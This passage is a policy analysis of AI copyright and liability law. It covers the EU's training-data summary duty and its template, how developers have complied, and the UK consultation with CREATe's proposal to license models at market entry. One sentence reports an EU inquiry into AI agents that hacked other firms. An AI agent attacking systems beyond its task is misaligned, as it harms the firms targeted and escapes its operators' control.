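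The hardest practical problem is proof. A rejected job applicant who suspects a biased recruitment tool would have to show that the tool caused the rejection, usually without seeing the data or the model. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have given claimants a right to evidence from providers of high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed a causal link between a provider's fault and the harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Such claimants must still rely on national rules on fault, which vary by country.

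The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

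Parts of this directive resemble the 2023 proposal. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update, much like the developer of the licence-plate reader. Firms responsible for the same damage are jointly liable and cannot exclude their liability to the victim by contract. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it does not help the rejected applicant or an author whose book a developer copied.

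### Disclosure as a defence or as a duty

The 2023 paper ends with a sentence on training data: "Only if inputs are sufficiently disclosed should developers be able to escape liability." Developers would earn a defence by disclosing their inputs, and the threat of liability would give them a reason to keep good records. Kretschmer and his co-authors do not define "sufficiently" or say who should receive the information. A photographer can learn from a public list that a company used her website, but a judge who wants to know why a system failed may need confidential technical records.

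The EU instead chose to require disclosure. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to make providers of generative AI publish a summary of their use of copyright-protected training data. In the 2024 article on the machine-learning lifecycle, Kretschmer and colleagues argued that developers keep their data secret because its legal status is uncertain and because secrecy gives them a competitive advantage. They counted mandatory disclosure among the EU measures likely to push AI development towards licensing. This is plausible because a developer that must reveal its sources is easier to sue and so has more reason to pay for a licence.

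Article 53(1)(d) of the final Act is broader than the Parliament's draft. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of all training content, protected or not, so they do not have to work out the copyright status of every item. Under the preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and must take account of trade secrets. The requirement also applies to open-source models.

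Publishing a good summary does not protect a developer from a copyright claim. The Act therefore requires disclosure but does not adopt the 2023 paper's proposal that disclosure could reduce a developer's liability.

### What Kretschmer has said about the duty

Kretschmer's most direct statement on Article 53(1)(d) is the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), which he signed with 16 other scholars and helped draft as a member of a six-person committee. Alexander Peukert, his co-author in 2023, did not participate or take a position because he was chairing the group that worked on the copyright rules in the Act's code of practice.

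The opinion dates from January 2025, six months before the Commission published the template for the summary. The signatories wanted summaries to explain how and when providers had respected opt-outs. They also asked the Commission to specify what developers must disclose about their access to training data, because both EU exceptions for text and data mining require lawful access.

The signatories also identified gaps in the Act itself. Organisations that only collect data, such as LAION or the web archive Common Crawl, are not model providers and so do not have to publish a summary. The Act provides for fines but does not let rightholders claim damages for a breach. The signatories suggested looking at competition law, where a finding against a company may lead to private claims. They also wanted authors and performers to be paid fairly when publishers or other rightholders license their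 works for training.

There is no known comment by Kretschmer on the final template, though his later work may contain one. The opinion shows what he wanted from the summary before the template was finalised, but other people's criticisms of the template can't be assumed to reflect his views.

### The template of July 2025

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires different levels of detail for different sources.

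| Source of training data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of data, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
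| Web pages it scraped | Its crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used chats or data from its other services, and which services |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for its type of content, such as text. Small firms need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Providers must also describe how they respected opt-outs and how their crawlers treated passwords and paywalls, which partly meets the European Copyright Society's request. The template does not settle whether the crawlers' access was lawful.

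It leaves out individual works, the names of licensing partners, the exact mix of sources, and material that a chatbot only looks up when answering. Providers give the total data size only in wide ranges. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so one model in it could have trained on up to 10,000 times as much text as another. Open Future criticises these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, since it had proposed precise figures.

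An illustrator with her own small website is unlikely to find it among the top 10% of domains. She can ask the company whether it scraped the site, but the Commission only recommends that the company answer. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will not check whether a model used a particular work. If the company took her pictures from Common Crawl, it need only name and link to that dataset, without listing the domains inside it, although she could search the dataset herself. Large publishers, whose sites hold much more material, will find the list of domains more useful. It should help them check whether developers respected their opt-outs, which is how Advocate General Szpunar expects rightholders to use the summary.

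In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues more broadly that disclosing a dataset's contents will not make companies accountable as long as the practices, standards and reasons behind their systems stay hidden.

The disclosure duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps in their disclosures if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

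### What developers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four from smaller developers and open projects, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

They scored each document on up to 242 points, giving full, half or no marks and more weight to important questions. The overall transparency score reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the overall usefulness score reflects whether readers can access and understand it. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 received 33% and 25%. In answer to a question about its use of public data, Microsoft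 wrote that it follows the law on personal information. However, Microsoft first released Phi-4 in 2024, so its formal summary may not be due until 2027.

The scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, so a high score does not necessarily mean that outsiders learn much. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, received 95% for usefulness partly because the template calls for so little information about licences. Blankvoort and colleagues also counted optional fields, so a provider can lose marks without breaking the law. They acknowledge they had not yet tested the method with rightholders or other intended users.

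In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, still reported no summaries from leading developers. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker run by Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries and had graded 64 of them. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta had a grade above C+, and most of their summaries received D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small developer, had the best grades. Based on a preliminary analysis, the tracker also listed 46 models, 14 of them from Google, whose providers should have published a summary but apparently had not. Large companies now mostly publish summaries, but these are often vague.

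The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that officials had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. A company that does not answer a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

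The AI Office is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this inquiry concerns AI agents that hacked other firms. No fine or formal decision over a training-data summary was publicly known by early December 2026.

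## The UK consultation and the proposal to free research before market entry, 2025 to 2026

The UK left the EU before it had to adopt the 2019 directive, so it has neither of the directive's data mining exceptions. In December 2024 the government proposed something close to Article 4, under which anyone may mine works whose owners have not opted out. Kretschmer and eleven co-authors, most of them at Glasgow, advised against it. They suggested letting all researchers copy freely until they bring a product to market, when they would have to deal with rightholders.

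### Section 29A and the plan of 2022

The UK's existing exception for text and data analysis is section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* dates to a 2014 amendment. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher must credit the source where practicable, and a contract cannot remove this permission. Giving the copy to anyone else or using it for another purpose infringes copyright unless the owner agrees.

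The Act does not define research. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* points out that, unlike Article 3, section 29A covers more than scientific research. The section also has no list of eligible institutions, so a local historian with a newspaper subscription can use the exception.

CREATe regards the ban on transfers as a key obstacle. Two universities studying the same novels cannot share one dataset, and neither can give it to a company partner or outsiders who want to check the results. Section 29A also covers only copyright, so a team that may lawfully copy every article in an archive could still infringe the separate database right by extracting them all.

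EARE (2025), an alliance that campaigns for wider mining rights, adds that the line between commercial and non-commercial work is hard to draw when public and private money fund the same project. It becomes harder still when a university project turns into a product. The statute contains a clear transfer ban, so CREATe's complaint does not depend on survey evidence, but the statute does not show how many projects the ban has stopped.

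The government had tried to remove the commercial limit before. In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office announced an exception for mining for any purpose, with no opt-out. Rightholders could still have charged for access to their works, but not separately for mining. The music industry and others objected, and ministers dropped the plan in early 2023. Talks on a voluntary code between AI firms and rightholders failed a year later.

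### The consultation and the case against opting out

The UK government's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024) offered four options. Option 0 left the law as it was, and option 1 required a licence for all training. Option 2 was a broad exception much like the 2022 plan. Option 3, which the government preferred, was an exception with an opt-out for rightholders and transparency duties for developers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ministers feared that option 1 would make the UK "a less attractive location for AI development" and thought option 2 "highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative and media sectors". They admitted that option 3 needed simple technical ways to opt out, which AI companies and the creative industries would have to build together.

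In its February 2025 response, CREATe objects that opt-outs are difficult to implement technically, raise costs and create hurdles to market entry. For example, a photographer's robots.txt file covers only one website, but the same picture may also appear on a newspaper's site, on a fan page and in an old dataset, none of which the photographer controls. Developers also have to look for opt-outs in several formats, and a start-up can't spread the cost of doing so over many products as a large firm can.

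Experience in the EU supports the point about cost. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) examines the experience of public and open-source developers, who either spend scarce money and computing time on opt-outs that follow no common standard or risk serious legal liability.

The same evidence gives less support to CREATe's alternative, which keeps permission as the default for commercial products. A start-up that must license everything it used will normally pay more than one that only has to check who has objected. CREATe answers that developers are moving to licences whatever the UK does, because they want good data and cannot be sure of the law in the major jurisdictions. That may well be true of the biggest firms, but it is less reassuring for small ones. Kretschmer and his co-authors had warned in 2024 that most new European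 firms could not afford to license the large catalogues.

### Copy first, license at launch

CREATe proposes extending section 29A to all research before market entry, commercial or not. Transparency and licensing duties would begin at market entry. In *Copyright and AI in the UK*, as revised for the journal GRUR International, Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025) call the government's plan a "missed opportunity" for a more straightforward policy.

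Suppose a university and a software company want to build a model that answers questions about British history from a newspaper archive the university subscribes to.

| Step | Section 29A today | CREATe's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The university copies the archive to study how language changes | Allowed | Allowed |
| It gives the dataset to the company | Infringes unless the newspapers agree | Intended to be allowed, as part of joint research |
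| The company uses the dataset to train a prototype it hopes to sell | Infringes unless the newspapers agree | Allowed, because the product is not yet on the market |
| The company launches the product | The company needs licences for its earlier copying | The company discloses its training data, and licensing duties begin |
| The newspapers receive a licence fee | Journalists get what their contracts provide | Freelance journalists also have a legal right to a share |

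The proposal replaces section 29A's test of the researcher's purpose with a test of whether a product has entered the market. Nobody has to decide whether a professor who is drafting a business plan is doing non-commercial research, and the newspapers can see when a product goes on sale. This is a clear improvement for partnerships like this one.

The two versions of the proposal differ slightly on what happens at launch. In the submission, transparency and licensing obligations "kick in" together. In the article, transparency obligations trigger "potential licensing". The difference could be worth a lot of money. If the company needs every licence before it can launch, one publisher can hold up a finished product, and the company cannot easily remove that publisher's archive from the model. If the company only has to disclose its sources at launch and can negotiate licences afterwards, the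 publisher cannot block the launch. A sensible company would approach the main publishers before training, which reduces the risk of a delay but gives up some of the freedom that the exception offers.

### Known deals and the creators' share

The day before it responded to the consultation, CREATe published *The AI licensing economy*, a short analysis of known agreements between content owners and AI developers. Brown (2025), in *Platforms and Publishers*, listed 100 confirmed deals between technology platforms and publishers by 19 February 2025, covering about 704 news brands. Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries* reports that a study for the British record industry's trade body counted 274 deals a year later. The second count covers more industries and includes some deals about identifying content and managing rights, so the two figures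 can't be used to measure growth.

The buyers include the largest developers, such as OpenAI, which has agreements with the Associated Press and with Condé Nast, the publisher of The New Yorker and Vogue. Much less is public about the terms. CREATe found that income from such deals "does not translate transparently into royalties for authors and performers". In evidence to a House of Lords committee, Reema Selhi of the artists' society DACS cited an agreement between the picture agency Getty Images and the AI search company Perplexity that gave Perplexity access to images and their metadata. She distinguished this from a copyright licence that benefits rightholders. DACS represents artists and wants them paid, but CREATe's finding is consistent with her evidence.

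CREATe's remedy is equitable remuneration. When a publisher or producer sells a licence to an AI developer, the authors, artists and performers would have a legal right to part of the money. UK law already gives performers a similar right to payment from the owner of a recording's copyright when a shop plays a commercial recording. They can assign this right only to a collecting society, no contract can exclude it, and the Copyright Tribunal can set the amount if the parties disagree. A similar rule for AI would protect novelists who signed away their rights long before AI training was foreseen.

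The sums could still be small. If a publisher licensed 50,000 books for £5 million and the law gave authors a quarter, they would receive £25 per book. That would do little to offset the fall in earnings that CREATe's surveys recorded. The right also depends on somebody selling a licence. An author whose publisher refuses to license books to AI companies would get nothing, and neither would an illustrator who kept her copyright and has no intermediary whose licence income she could share. Martin Senftleben's proposed levy does not depend on a licence, but it would not pay individuals either. CREATe's right is simpler because the publisher already has the money and should know whose books it licensed.

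### Models trained abroad and Getty v Stability AI

UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, so a company can train its model in a country with more permissive rules and then offer it to British customers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) calls this the major difference between the government's plan and the EU approach, because the EU restricts the deployment of models whose developers ignored its copyright law, wherever the training took place.

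Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the UK. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place there. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy", which nobody may knowingly import or distribute in the course of business. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument. It accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks that appeared in some generated images. A week later, the Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics in ChatGPT.

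Getty took the copyright point to the Court of Appeal in 2026. As the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates, the case is limited. The appeal cannot decide whether training in the UK infringes copyright, because Getty abandoned the training claim.

CREATe deals with foreign training mainly through transparency. A duty that begins when a product enters the UK market can apply equally to models from California and Glasgow, because it depends on where the product is sold. In 2025, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a more direct approach in an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which would have made every model marketed in the UK comply with UK copyright law, including during training. The government resisted, and the compromise required it to publish a report and an economic assessment.

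If foreign developers only had to disclose their training data, while British developers also had to buy licences, training abroad would be cheaper. Extending the licensing duty to foreign models would remove that advantage, but Parliament would need to create the duty expressly. On the High Court's reasoning in Getty, selling a model that stores no works does not infringe copyright, so ordinary copyright law gives rightholders no claim when the model launches. They could also lack a claim against a British developer, because its copying during research would have been lawful.

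### What counts as market entry

Market entry is harder to identify when a university posts a model online for anyone to download, as often happens, than when a company starts charging for a chatbot. Open Future notes that publicly funded European projects must share at least their models' weights (the numerical parameters produced by training), which anyone can then use commercially. Many of these developers therefore rely on Article 4 and accept its opt-outs, even though they work in the public interest.

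CREATe's proposal could run into the same problem. If posting a model's weights counts as market entry, a university would owe licence fees on something it gives away. If it does not, a company could pay a university to train a model, wait for the free release and build a product on it without a licence. One solution is to require disclosure from anyone who releases a model, but licences only from firms that use it commercially. Those firms could then see what they had to license. This would fit the view in the 2023 paper that liability for an open-source model falls first on whoever adapts it, though some small firms might find the fees too high.

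Market entry is harder to define when a model is used only internally. Suppose a bank trains a model on financial newspapers and uses it to choose investments. It may earn millions without ever offering the model to a customer. If "market entry" means supply to others, the bank never has to pay. If it means any commercial use, the proposal brings back the question it was supposed to avoid, which is when research stops and business begins. That question would at least arise later, after the partners had shared their data and built something. A workable statute would still need to define commercial use, perhaps as the point at which a firm relies on the model in its ordinary business.

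Models that run on a user's own machine complicate both cases. CREATe notes that powerful open models now run on a laptop and that there is no clear liability regime for intermediaries such as Hugging Face, which hosts models, and Ollama, which helps people run them. It also says copyright is hard to enforce against locally trained models before anyone commercialises them. This is a decent argument for waiting until market entry, since rightholders would give up a claim they could seldom enforce, but it does not address models that people share for free. The IPKat's *Running a Tintin model locally on your laptop might just transform copyright* adds that users can change a local model's settings to make its output more random, and so perhaps more parodic. The supplier may then have little influence over whether a given picture infringes.

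### The rival proposals

Supporters of a broad exception think CREATe gives developers too little. The think tank Onward recommends in *Permission to learn* a rule like Japan's and Singapore's that would let companies mine works for commercial purposes while copyright still applied to what their models produce. Onward expects researchers and firms to leave if the UK does not adopt such a rule. The copyright scholar Sag argues in *A handful of cherries does not make a sundae* that content licences cannot solve AI's training-data problem, even though four large developers have together spent hundreds of millions of dollars on deals with publishers.

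Sag's argument is a serious problem for CREATe's plan. A few hundred deals for large catalogues are evidence that a market exists, but they don't show that this market could supply a model trained on billions of web pages written by millions of people. In their 2024 article, Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç doubted that any collective body could assemble enough rights. A developer benefits much less from the freedom to experiment if it knows that it can never license the result.

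India's government is considering a scheme that avoids this difficulty. According to LexBlog, the scheme would combine a broad mining exception with royalties set under a statutory licence, which developers would pay once they commercialise their systems. The timing resembles that in CREATe's proposal, but a developer with a finished model would not have to negotiate with each owner. However, rightholders would lose the power to refuse, which CREATe's opt-in default protects.

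The opposing view is that developers should need a licence from the first copy. A House of Lords committee recommended a "licensing-first" approach in March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026), the committee also wanted developers to disclose their training data in more detail than the EU's summaries require. On this view, CREATe's exception would let a company spend years developing a product with other people's work, call it research, and start negotiating only when the model is too valuable to abandon.

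That objection is strong for a large AI company, whose research and product development are hard to tell apart, but much weaker for two universities that want to share a dataset. Parliament could free academic partnerships, including those with companies, and leave purely commercial development under the licensing rule. CREATe would dislike this change because it brings back the split between commercial and non-commercial research, but the change would remove most of the obstacles CREATe documents in section 29A.

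### The government's report of March 2026 and after

The UK government withdrew its support for option 3 in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March. Most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation rejected the option. Many repeated or built on campaign templates, so the total reflects how well the creative industries organised more than what the public thinks. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked option 3, because they found it more restrictive than the rules abroad.

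The government abandoned the opt-out, which CREATe had opposed, but so many others also opposed it that CREATe's influence is impossible to isolate. The government promised to collect more evidence, consider other approaches and watch litigation and markets abroad, but it did not propose a market-entry exception. It will work with industry to develop best practice on transparency, which may inform later legislation. It will not intervene in the licensing market for now, which leaves no immediate room for a remuneration right. The government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* covers only the four original options, so it does not estimate what CREATe's plan would cost or bring in.

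A commentary on Mondaq describes the new policy as "see how it goes". The caution is understandable, since the government admits it does not know how much investment a change in the law would attract. It is harder to defend for the narrow problem of sharing research data, which Parliament could fix with a short amendment, without forecasting the AI industry.

Little changed during the rest of the year. In May the government confirmed that it no longer favoured an opt-out. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, welcomed this in Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) and said an opt-out would have placed an unfair burden on individual rightholders. In August, ministers responded to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyright works in training data. They referred to a review of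 how creators can control their work online, which would look at best practice on transparency. CREATe has continued to collect evidence, and its AI Licence Tracker follows new deals between content providers and AI developers.

In a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked the creative industries minister which minister and department now led on AI and copyright after a reorganisation of government. She also asked when the review would appear and what the government was doing to help smaller creators benefit from collective licensing. She requested answers by 30 October.
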